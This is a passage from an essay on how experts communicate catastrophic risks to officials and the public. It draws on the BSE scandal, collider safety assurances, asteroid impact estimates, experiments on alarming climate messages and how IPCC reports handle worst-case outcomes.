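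In Colo's model, an expert is tempted to exaggerate a risk, but the argument also applies to understating one. Colo and Pommey give the example of health authorities that want many people to accept a vaccine and so have a motive to play down its side effects. Citizens who know this discount official statements about safety, including honest ones. Similarly, if a minister knows that an adviser makes a pandemic sound larger or smaller to influence ministers, the minister learns what the adviser wants but little about the pandemic. The expert in the model has good intentions, but the problem still arises. Even if the expert also cares about accuracy, listeners can't believe every detail as long as the expert cares about what they do.

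The model leaves out several things that help real advisers. Its expert has no reputation to protect, no rival and no evidence that anyone can check. Colo and Pommey acknowledge that this is an extreme case, and think it fits climate science best in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A minister can ask to see the calculations or consult someone else, and often has much the same goal as the adviser, such as protecting the country from a pandemic. Colo and Pommey cite experiments by the political scientist Arthur Lupia in which a speaker's credibility depended on whether listeners thought the speaker was knowledgeable and shared their interests. Once he accounted for both, political party made no further difference. The experiments support the model's premise that listeners consider a speaker's motives, but they do not test its threshold.

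### "Perfectly safe" beef

BSE, or "mad cow disease", in Britain is a well-documented case of a disaster disproving official reassurances. Government vets identified this fatal brain disease of cattle in 1986. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone's *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, the agriculture ministry had to protect consumers while promoting the food industry. The ministry kept the disease quiet at first, and the government's chief medical officer heard about it only in March 1988. Officials initially chose not to require farmers to report cases, partly because this "might imply to the general public we know something they don't".

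In May 1990 the government's expert committee warned that nobody could justifiably claim there was no risk to humans. On 7 June the agriculture minister told MPs that British beef was "perfectly safe" and claimed that science clearly supported this. The committee also drafted a paper saying that no scientist could guarantee that beef was safe. An official later forwarded the paper to ministers and told them that the "most potentially inflammatory" passages had been removed.

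On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE (mad cow disease) had probably spread to people. In 2000 a public inquiry led by Lord Phillips found that the earlier impression of safety was "a significant factor leading to the public feeling of betrayal", as quoted by the Infected Blood Inquiry.

The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* describes a policy of "sedation", which officials adopted to prevent panic and protect beef exports. Phillips did not conclude that the government had lied. Most officials sincerely thought the risk was remote, but "they did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude", according to the report, as quoted in The Independent. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) notes that the government did not conceal the growing scientific knowledge about BSE. However, the government failed to tell people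 that experts had come to think human infection was more likely.

Some of the reassurance depended on leaving information out. The Telegraph reports that the inquiry criticized Sir Donald Acheson, the chief medical officer, for calling beef safe without explaining why he thought so. He considered it safe only because slaughterhouses were removing the parts that might carry infection. Anyone who knew that could have asked how reliably the slaughterhouses removed them.

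The case supports the critics' account of how trust is lost, and shows that officials can lose it even when they believe most of what they say. It doesn't establish how much of the anger came from the reassurances and how much from the discovery that people had caught a fatal disease from their food. Nobody knows how the public would have reacted if the minister had said in 1990 that beef was probably safe but that scientists weren't certain. The inquiry nevertheless said, as The Independent reports, that an advisory committee should not "water down its formulated assessment of risk" for fear of alarming the public.

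### A correction that few people saw

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) identifies faults in the safety assurances for the particle collider that a US government laboratory started up in 2000. Kent found the faults by reading the assurances, without a disaster to expose them. The feared catastrophe was that "killer strangelets", which are hypothetical particles, would fuse with ordinary matter and eventually consume the Earth. Similar collisions happen naturally in space, so physicists used the survival of the Moon and the stars to calculate upper limits on the danger.

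Dar and colleagues put the chance of a fast catastrophe below 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this limit "safe and stringent". With six billion people then alive, the limit allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that any government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Dar and colleagues also claimed that the limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But over that time, which is 50 million ten-year runs, the limit allows a more than even chance that the Earth is destroyed.

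After Kent's criticism, the laboratory's revised report no longer called a limit of 1 in 10,000 comfortable and left open what limit would be acceptable. Its most cautious revised figure still allowed 60,000 expected deaths. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory neither sought new approval based on the revised report nor told the press about it. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original version.

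Kent accepts that the true risk may be zero. The physicists had theoretical arguments that most of their colleagues found convincing, and they were probably right that the collider was safe, but they were wrong to say that the limits alone proved it. Kent warns that the public may take such statements for public relations, which would damage the credibility of all scientists who speak about risk, though he gives no measurements of trust to support this. The laboratory may well have avoided some embarrassment by correcting its report quietly, but people who learn of the correction later have more reason for suspicion than the original mistake gave them. Kent proposes agreeing on how much risk is acceptable before anyone calculates it, and involving experts who have no stake in the experiment.

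### Admitting doubt and bad news

Officials often reassure people because they expect to lose trust if they express doubt or give bad news. Experiments suggest the loss is small. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the numbers were. Those told about the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the numbers and the source was only slightly lower. Most of the drop came when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range, which is relevant to climate assessments that express probabilities in words such as "likely".

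Petersen and colleagues surveyed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes for *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021). Participants who read openly about a vaccine's drawbacks became less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust. An adviser who is open about bad news may therefore fail to win the immediate decision but be more persuasive later.

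*The negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux et al., 2022) came closer to testing the critics' whole argument. In the study, 328 British adults read either a confident government announcement about how well a vaccine worked or one that acknowledged uncertainty. All of them then read conflicting information. Trust in the government fell further among those who had read the confident version, a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The conflicting information came minutes later in a questionnaire, whereas in the BSE case it came years later, with news of a fatal disease.

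### False alarms and an invented estimate

Exaggeration can damage trust too, and people who warn of catastrophes have more opportunity to exaggerate. The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes in the United States killed more people in areas where a higher proportion of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that proportion raised expected deaths by 12–29%, probably because people who have sheltered from several tornadoes that never came are slower to shelter from the next one.

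In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with the help of advice that was sometimes wrong. A slightly lower rate of false alarms made no significant difference, but telling participants the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

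A false alarm doesn't prove that the forecaster exaggerated. When a forecaster accurately gives a 30% chance of a tornado, there will be no tornado seven times out of ten. How much quiet years should count against a warning depends on the probability it gave. Suppose an adviser says that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening each year. An official is 80% confident that the adviser is right, and thinks the real chance is 2% if the adviser is exaggerating. Ten years without the disaster have an 11% chance if the adviser is right and an 82% chance if the adviser is exaggerating, so they would reduce the official's confidence to 34%. If the adviser had instead claimed a yearly chance of 0.1%, ten quiet years would be almost no evidence of exaggeration, because they would be about 99% likely even if the claim were true.

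An exaggerated claim about a very unlikely catastrophe is therefore hard to expose by waiting, but readers can still check where the number came from. Peter Sandman traces one such number in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction in order to weigh the interests of future generations in its model. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project, a research group, wrote that the review had "suggested" this chance. A prominent quotation in the group's report then called the number an "estimate" and said that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. *The Atlantic* built an article around the comparison.

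A critic on Tumblr traced the number to its source. The Global Priorities Project published a correction that linked to the criticism, and *The Atlantic* changed its article, though its correction note gave the chance as .01 instead of .001. Sandman thinks the researchers did about as much as anyone could reasonably expect, and that the case for taking precautions never depended on the number. The true chance could be higher or lower than 0.1%, since nobody can measure it. The report exaggerated how much anyone knew about it. Sandman describes a similar mistake in 2004, when journalists presented 2 to 7.4 million deaths from a flu pandemic as an official prediction. An economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had produced those numbers by entering assumptions into a program.

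### Raising and withdrawing a small probability

In December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. By the end of January 2025 they put the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 at over 1%, enough for an international warning network to issue a notice. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February, then fell to about 0.004% within a week.

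The estimated chance of a hit normally rises and then falls even for an asteroid that will miss, though this may look like an alarm followed by a retreat. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, with the Earth somewhere on it. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. When further observations shorten the line so that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost zero. Each estimate was right given what the astronomers knew at the time.

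NASA and the European Space Agency published each change in the estimated chance of disaster and said from early on that it would probably fall to zero. They also calculated the chance separately and broadly agreed, which made it harder to suspect either of them of exaggerating. The episode shows that agencies can publish a small probability of disaster, raise it and withdraw it within weeks. Establishing whether people trusted the agencies less as a result would require a survey from before and after.

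Withdrawing a warning doesn't always restore confidence. Colo and Pommey cite research on the temporary suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, which left people more sceptical of all vaccines even after authorities had reviewed its safety and recommended it again. They conclude that people suspected manipulation. People may also have learned from the suspension that vaccines can have rare side effects. Unlike the astronomers, the authorities had reversed their own advice, so changing course looked more like admitting a mistake.

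Pandemic and AI risks have no equivalent of the next night's telescope observations. An adviser who lowers an estimate of those risks can explain why, but the official has to take much more of the explanation on trust.

### Whose trust is at stake

Almost all this evidence concerns the public's trust in authorities. In the BSE case, the expert committee had told policy-makers about the uncertainty, and a minister then gave the public a more reassuring account, so the case is a poor guide to how ministers come to distrust advisers. Members of Parliament were in a position more like the public's, and one complained that ministers' answers to the House had been "misleading and inadequate" (Hansard, 2001).

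Officials can judge an adviser better than the public can because they meet the same people repeatedly, can question them and can ask a second expert. This gives a candid adviser a better chance of being believed, as Colo and Pommey expect, and it makes understatement easier to detect. Lawmakers are used to asking what a speaker stands to gain, and some ask this when AI companies warn about their own products.

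However, an official may not want the full truth. In February 1988, agriculture ministry officials recommended slaughtering sick cattle and compensating the farmers. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone report that the minister refused, partly because he thought it would hurt exports. A minister like that might welcome a low estimate of the risk and feel little resentment when it proved wrong. But a minister who had repeated the estimate to Parliament in good faith would have to answer for it there, and would have strong reason not to rely again on the adviser who supplied it.

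## Experiments on alarming and moderate climate messages

Alarming messages about climate change have small effects on most people, and the direction of the effect depends on what researchers measure. In the largest experiment, a gloomy text made people more willing to share climate information but less willing to do tedious work to get trees planted. Nearly all the research tests members of the public, and hardly any of it compares a large stated risk with a smaller one, which is the comparison a government adviser would most want.

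### Early findings against alarm

Two widely cited publications encouraged campaigners to avoid frightening people about the climate. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reported two studies of how people respond to pictures and icons of climate change. Frightening ones attracted attention but were generally poor at engaging people personally.

Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, proposed that dire climate messages can increase scepticism by threatening many people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. People can protect that belief by doubting that the climate is warming. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes the first of two experiments. In it, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, rated how just they thought the world was, then read a news article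 about global warming that ended with either dire warnings or solutions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the dire ending increased scepticism, while the ending with solutions reduced it.

The second experiment had 45 online participants. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and half unscrambled sentences with the opposite message. The task was meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world before they answered questions about climate change. Because the groups differed in this task, the experiment tested the just-world explanation more than the effect of alarming messages.

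Both articles in Feinberg and Willer's experiment described a dire problem. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) describes one as dire and unsolvable and the other, whose readers became less sceptical, as dire and solvable. The experiment therefore supports telling people about a remedy, as does the research on fear and efficacy. It does not directly support describing a smaller disaster, although Feinberg and Willer suggested that less dire messages might work better.

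Willer and colleagues, a team that includes both of the original researchers, also say that the 2011 studies were underpowered, meaning too small to detect the effect reliably. A study with 97 people in two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. In larger experiments, climate messages mostly change belief and policy support by about a tenth of a standard deviation or less. Small studies that find a significant effect usually overestimate its size. The team planned new versions of the experiments with 6,860 participants in total, but the plan alone is not evidence about whether the original result holds up.

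Some early evidence in favour of alarming messages has not been replicated. An experiment published in 2018 found that a threatening message about climate change made people see more risk and feel more inclined towards activism. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated it with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, but could not reproduce these effects. FORRT's *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in an atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed because a separate finding about humour and age was replicated.

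### A gloomy text in 63 countries

The best evidence comes from an "intervention tournament", in which researchers compare many strategies with the same control group. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven strategies on 59,440 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the strategies or to a control group that read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*, with about 5,000 people in each group.

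The researchers then measured four things. Participants rated statements such as "Climate change is a global emergency" from 0 to 100, and rated their support for nine climate policies on a similar scale. They also said whether they would share a social media post about cutting emissions by eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could search up to eight pages, each with 60 numbers, for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for every page completed.

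One group read a text in the "doom and gloom" style that some climate communicators use. According to the text, climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and people who worried mainly about melting glaciers and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The text, which came with pictures, described consequences but not remedies. Participants rated their emotions before and after reading it.

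In *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024) later analysed 51,224 of the participants by political leaning. They split each country's sample at the midpoint of its answers on a liberal-to-conservative scale. The table combines the two analyses.

| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy text | Most effective strategy overall |
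|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | No significant change among liberals or conservatives | Describing recent disasters nearby: +2.3 |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | No significant change among liberals; a fall among conservatives | Writing a letter for a child to read as an adult: +2.6 |
| Willingness to share the post | +12.1% | The gloomy text |
| Trees planted (0–8) | A fall among both liberals and conservatives | None did better than the control text |

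The result for belief is evidence against the idea that frightening messages commonly cause denial. With groups this large, even a fairly small average drop in belief should have been detectable. But the tournament did not measure whether participants believed in a just world, so a minority might still have reacted as Feinberg and Willer expected.

The gain in sharing was much larger than any other effect, and it extended to people who generally did not believe in climate change. Participants agreed to share a post with a practical tip, which the post called an "easy way" to fight climate change. Alarm may have made people want to do something just before the researchers offered them an action that took one click. But participants only said they were willing to share the post, and the analysis left out the third of them who did not use social media.

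Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people may have planted fewer trees because a few trees seemed pointless against such an enormous danger. Some participants may also have run out of patience. The four strategies that reduced tree planting on average were among those that took longest to complete, and tree planting came at the end of a survey that people expected to take 15 minutes. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time, so impatience probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

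### How strong is the backfire on policy?

Support for policy is the outcome closest to what governments do, and the gloomy text reduced it only slightly among conservatives. On the 100-point scale, the text's effect was about 1.7 points less favourable among conservatives than among liberals. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but the researchers tested eleven strategies, which weakens this evidence. If none of them affected the two groups differently, and the tests were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one difference would be significant at the usual 5% level.

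Vlasceanu and colleagues found a similar result when they divided people by belief instead of politics. The gloomy text lowered policy support among people whose initial belief in climate change was between 0 and about 65 out of 100. This makes the effect somewhat more credible, but both analyses use the same data. The researchers also had to estimate people's initial belief, because they measured belief only after the messages.

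It is also unclear whether politics causes the difference. *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments*, by Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues, re-analyses earlier experiments and points to a problem called omitted interaction bias. For example, if a gloomy text puts off older people, and conservatives are older on average, an analysis that considers only politics would wrongly attribute the effect to politics.

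Error could also have come from the researchers' exclusion of 29% of the 83,927 people who finished the survey, mainly for not paying attention. One attention check and a practice page for the tree task came after the messages, so the messages could have influenced who remained in the sample. The backfire on policy is plausible but not established.

### Alarm with something to do

Other strategies in the tournament also provide evidence about presenting a catastrophic risk as a smaller problem, although the researchers did not design them to test this. In one, the researchers first told participants that the world could warm by up to 6.5°C by 2100, and that "super hurricanes", gigantic wildfires and extreme shortages of food and water would become commonplace. Participants then wrote a letter from their future selves in 2030, saying what they wished their past selves had done.

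This strategy increased both belief and policy support among liberals and conservatives. Its description of the future was almost as frightening as the gloomy text, so extreme outcomes evidently don't always put conservatives off. The letter may have helped by turning attention to what people could do, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect because the two strategies also differed in wording, pictures and the amount of writing involved.

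One strategy gave participants examples of successful collective action, including the recovery of the ozone layer and local protests in the American Midwest that led five governors to plan a network of chargers for electric cars. These examples resemble Karl Weick's small wins because each is a concrete result. They raised belief and policy support on both sides of politics but reduced conservatives' tree planting, as the letter from the future did.

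The strategy closest to presenting a smaller problem in place of a catastrophic one described recent disasters in the participant's own region. Americans, for example, read about Hurricanes Harvey and Irma and the heat wave of 2021. Participants also read that people's ability to cope was reaching its limits, so the text used the disasters to introduce a larger danger rather than to replace it. This strategy increased belief in climate change more than any other, among conservatives as well as liberals. But it significantly increased policy support only among liberals, and it reduced tree planting in both groups.

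Later work suggests that whether a message is positive or negative may matter less than which emotions it evokes. *Climate Communications Evoking both Negative and Positive Emotions Drive Advocacy*, a preprint, reports how 17 strategies affected the emotions and advocacy of 31,324 US residents, followed by a smaller experiment with 1,986 people. The preprint identifies anger, guilt, sadness and hope as the emotions that did most to encourage advocacy. The debate about alarming messages is mostly about fear, which is not among those four.

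Swissinfo's *Emotions beat facts at promoting climate action, says study* reports a broader University of Geneva analysis that pooled 71 studies with 216,000 participants. Almost all of the 15 strategies had positive effects on intentions, behaviour and support for climate policy, and campaigns that aroused strong emotions did particularly well. Appeals to responsibility did little and could cause mistrust. These results are more encouraging than those of the tournament by Vlasceanu and colleagues, where most effects were close to zero. However, pooled results can be too favourable if researchers publish their successes more readily than their failures, whereas the tournament reported all eleven of its strategies together. Strong emotions also include hope, so the Geneva result does not by itself support gloomy messages.

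### Calling it a crisis, a health problem or an economic one

Some campaigners make climate change sound more dangerous by calling it a crisis. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* describes an experiment with 10,527 people that tested this wording. Some participants read that scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, while others also read that scientists agree it is a crisis.

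The plain message made people's ideas about what scientists think more accurate, by 0.47 standard deviations. It increased belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10, hardly affected worry, and did not directly increase support for public action. Adding the word "crisis" did not change these effects, so the stronger description neither put participants off nor persuaded them more. Advisers may therefore have little reason to fear that the word will put people off, at least among the public.

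Others argue from present benefits, such as health or money. The evidence that this works is also weak. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a systematic review from 2026, covers six studies of whether health messages make people intend to live more sustainably. None found a significant advantage over messages about the environment or national security, or over no message. Some studies without random assignment found that people became more willing to sign petitions or join environmental groups after reading about health, but randomised trials generally found no difference.

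The contrast between the two kinds of study is a reason to be cautious about advice from practitioners. A campaigner who talks about asthma and sees the audience become more supportive can't tell whether a different message would have worked as well, because no comparable audience heard one. In 2016 the political scientists Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath also found that reframing climate policy around other benefits had little effect on public support for it. Health and economic arguments may still help persuade a finance minister, who has to justify a budget, but experiments on the public provide little evidence that they would.

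Studies often find that support for policy is hard to change, and researchers have tested many messages. Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021) collected 396 measured effects from 76 American experiments on climate attitudes. The Climate Advocacy Lab reviewed 76 persuasion tests in a summary for campaigners and concluded that messages change beliefs more easily than support for measures such as carbon regulation. It therefore recommends measuring policy support separately.

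### A gloomier tone and a larger risk

None of these experiments shows whether an adviser should leave out the worst outcomes, because researchers have mostly varied a message's tone, ending or label rather than the risk it states. Tone is how frightening or hopeful a message sounds, while the stated risk is what the message claims could happen and how likely it is. A speaker can describe 4°C of warming calmly or 2°C in terrifying language. The tournament compared the gloomy text with a passage from Dickens, so it tested gloom against no climate message, not against a milder account of the same danger.

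To test scaling down directly, researchers would need at least four groups:

| | No plan offered | The same plan offered |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate disaster | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Worst plausible disaster | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If group 4 supported the plan as strongly as group 2, an adviser could describe the worst outcomes without reducing support for it. Much weaker support in group 4 would mean that candour conflicts with persuasion. Feinberg and Willer's articles are closest to groups 3 and 4, since both were dire and only one ended with solutions. Their experiment had no equivalent of groups 1 and 2.

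Climate messages also differ from warnings about a pandemic or an asteroid in what they say about probability. The gloomy text presented climate change as already happening and getting worse. The warning of 6.5°C gave an upper limit but no estimate of how likely it was. Peter Sandman claims that people dismiss the very largest disasters because they assume such disasters are almost impossible, and testing that claim requires a message that mentions a small probability. Climate research is therefore more relevant to denial and a sense of futility than to the neglect of unlikely events.

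### From public opinion to government policy

Experiments on the public are relevant to government response because public support may affect policy. Vlasceanu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which public support was the best predictor of whether governments adopted climate policies. A message that increased support might then lead to laws, if enough voters heard it, remembered it and made politicians notice. But part of the correlation may arise because people get used to policies their government has already adopted and come to support them.

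The effects would also be smaller across a whole population than in the experiment. The best strategy in the tournament raised policy support by 2.6 points. If a campaign got one voter in five to write the letter and the effect never faded, average support would rise by about half a point on a scale where the average was already 72, a change few ministers would notice. Real campaigns would probably do worse, because the researchers measured support within minutes of a single exposure, and participants had agreed to spend that time on a survey.

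An average of 72 is also less encouraging than it looks, because the nine policies included laws to keep oceans clean, which hardly anyone opposes, as well as higher taxes on fuel, flights, meat and dairy. Governments find the taxes difficult, and people can support a tax in a questionnaire without having to pay it. Stated views can also be a poor guide to action. In the tournament's control group, conservatives believed in climate change less than liberals did and supported climate policies less, yet they planted just as many trees.

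Vlasceanu and colleagues conclude that governments may have to lead, because public belief and support are already so high and messages have so little effect. Nathan and Hyams noted that senior officials have long accepted the science too. If voters and officials broadly agree, better wording for either group is unlikely to be the main thing missing.

Public alarm might still affect the earlier stages of a government's response. An official may ask for a briefing because a frightening story is spreading, even if the story has persuaded nobody to accept a tax. The tournament's large effect on sharing makes this possible, though participants only said whether they would share a post.

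Researchers have begun to measure behaviour that politicians are more likely to notice. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) compares 17 strategies for getting people to share information and act in daily life. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) examines public, political and financial advocacy. A letter to a representative or a donation to a campaign is a better sign of political pressure than a survey rating, but still several steps away from a vote in parliament.

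### The missing experiments on officials

All these experiments tested students, volunteers or members of the public. A minister might react more strongly than they did, because a minister can do something about the danger, or less strongly, because alarming briefings are routine. Such reactions are hard to predict. In a forecasting exercise linked to the tournament, academics predicted the effects on Americans' belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group predicted the effects on tree planting more accurately than simple rules such as assuming no effect. Advisers may also struggle to predict what a minister will do after hearing extinction mentioned, even if they are sure how the minister will take it.

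The small number of politicians is a serious obstacle to testing messages on them. An effect of 2.6 points is about 0.13 standard deviations on the tournament's policy scale. Researchers would need roughly 930 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The British House of Commons has 650 members, so an experiment on all of them would probably fail to detect an effect as large as the best one in the tournament.

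Testing for a larger effect on something lawmakers do would be more practical. Researchers could send each lawmaker one of two short letters offering the same briefing, then count how many accept the briefing. One letter would describe a moderate disaster, and the other would add the worst plausible one. If 20% accepted after one letter and 10% after the other, about 200 lawmakers per letter would give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference.

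## How climate assessments for governments handle the worst cases

Scientists who write climate assessments for governments have to decide which outcomes to mention and how likely to call them, whereas most experiments on climate messages varied how frightening the message sounded. The most influential assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body created in 1988. Some critics think its reports play down the worst cases, and others think the reports give those cases too much space.

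### How the IPCC writes and approves a report

IPCC authors assess published research. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) reports that one full assessment involved 782 authors, 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000 review comments. Separate working groups cover the physical science, the impacts and the possible responses, and each writes a long report and a short Summary for Policymakers. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) explains that experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments then review the text again.

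Government delegates and scientists then meet to approve the summary line by line, and all the governments present have to agree. The governments "accept" the underlying chapters without debating individual lines. The IPCC (2024) considers that line-by-line approval makes the summary clearer, and that the scientists' presence keeps it consistent with the chapters. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, agrees that the scientists limit what delegates can rewrite, but finds that some sentences still become vaguer or disappear.

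The worst outcomes can be left out of a climate assessment at several stages. Researchers may not have studied them. Governments negotiate each report's outline, and Third World Network describes a dispute among them over how the next report should treat tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a change becomes abrupt or irreversible. Authors may leave out an outcome because they can't agree on it, and delegates may cut it from the summary. An outcome cut from the summary can remain in a chapter, but authors know that hardly anyone except reviewers, colleagues and students reads a whole chapter.

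Delegates try to influence the text. In 1990 the American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, and the Soviet delegation wanted the report to mention possible benefits to farming. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* claims that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened a summary in 2023. Delegates do not always succeed. *Changing climate change* describes how China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage in 2013 that linked warming to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted. The authors had prepared for this opposition, and the passage survived.

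Some of the fiercest struggles Hughes describes were over which countries count as developed. That classification affects who has to cut emissions, but has little to do with how bad the worst outcomes sound. The scientists themselves left out the worst case in the best-documented example of such an omission.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend towards the less alarming estimate, although sceptics often accuse them of exaggerating. The paper calls this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Brysse and colleagues collected studies that compared IPCC projections with later observations.

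| Subject | IPCC projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | A rise of under 2 mm a year (2001 report) | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Temperature | A range of possible warming (2001 report) | 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, in the upper part of the range |
| Arctic sea ice in summer | Model projections in the 2007 report | Less ice in 2007 than in the worst case |
| Temperature and sea level | The first report's projections (1990) | Both rose less than projected |

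The 2007 report's conclusions about hurricanes were only slightly more forceful than those a panel of ten experts with varied views reached in 2010.

The IPCC's underestimates are mostly limited to ice and sea level, and its temperature projections after 1990 were about right. Ice and sea level are connected because melting ice raises the sea, and several of the studies used much of the same data. A decade or so of measurements is also a short test of projections for a century.

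Brysse and colleagues trace the bias to the values of science. Scientists prize restraint, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a less dramatic one. Standard statistical tests have a similar effect, because they set a stricter limit on the chance of reporting an effect that isn't real than on the chance of missing one that is. Political attacks on climate scientists add to the bias, but Brysse and colleagues doubt that they explain all of it. Many geologists were just as reluctant to accept that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, though no industry was pressuring them.

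In some cases, scientists may simply leave out what they can't calculate. IPCC projections had not included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. If the missing processes mostly add to warming, the projections will be too low even when no one is afraid of sounding dramatic. A clear list of what scientists left out would then help more than greater courage.

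There is some evidence, however, that scientists fear raising false alarms. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. Its scientists had measured high levels of a chemical that destroys ozone, but the late winter was unusually warm and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said that it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole did form in 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the scientists who discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told researchers that climate scientists' best guesses for many scenarios had been worse than those in the IPCC report. This is only one scientist's impression, but if he was right, the report understated the risk.

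The IPCC has also overstated a danger. According to *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, its 2007 report wrongly predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within 25 years. After that error and a scandal over scientists' emails, the IPCC changed its procedures and set up a task force to restore its credibility. Anyone who watched this would have learned to be careful about overestimates.

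### The West Antarctic ice sheet in 2007

If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, the sea would rise by three to six metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. The IPCC's third report, in 2001, described a scientific consensus about this danger. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why the consensus had disappeared by the fourth report, in 2007.

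Part of the reason was new evidence. Researchers had seen parts of the ice sheet change much faster than the models predicted. Some experts thought this was a temporary fluctuation, while many others reconsidered the ice sheet's future. According to Brysse and colleagues, the authors of the 2007 report could have

- used the existing models and explained their faults;
- made several simpler estimates and published them all;
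- called their total a probable lower bound;
- counted only what they could calculate well.

They chose the last option, with a small allowance for ice continuing to flow into the sea at about its current rate. This gave a projected sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Grist notes that the summary acknowledged that the ice sheets might contribute more, but the main numbers did not include this, so a planner who copied only the numbers would have taken 59 centimetres for something close to the maximum.

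In another, more alarming volume of the same assessment, the IPCC (2007) expressed medium confidence that warming of 1–4°C would melt at least part of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly of the West Antarctic ice sheet, raising sea levels by four to six metres or more over centuries to millennia. The two volumes are consistent because they cover different periods, but an official who read only one would have thought of sea-level rise in centimetres or in metres, depending on which one it was.

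Higher figures for the near future were already circulating. RealClimate (2006), a blog by climate scientists, mentioned suggestions that the sea could rise by a metre a century, though it called the evidence extremely sparse. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) describes a lawyer challenging him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that a rise of more than a metre this century was likely. He couldn't think of one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern among specialists in private. He blamed their public silence on "scientific reticence".

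Several scientists who wrote the report told interviewers that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had. That is believable, since some of the newer research had not yet passed peer review. Two years later, the Pew Center (2009) reported that new estimates of sea-level rise by 2100 were significantly larger, some as high as two metres.

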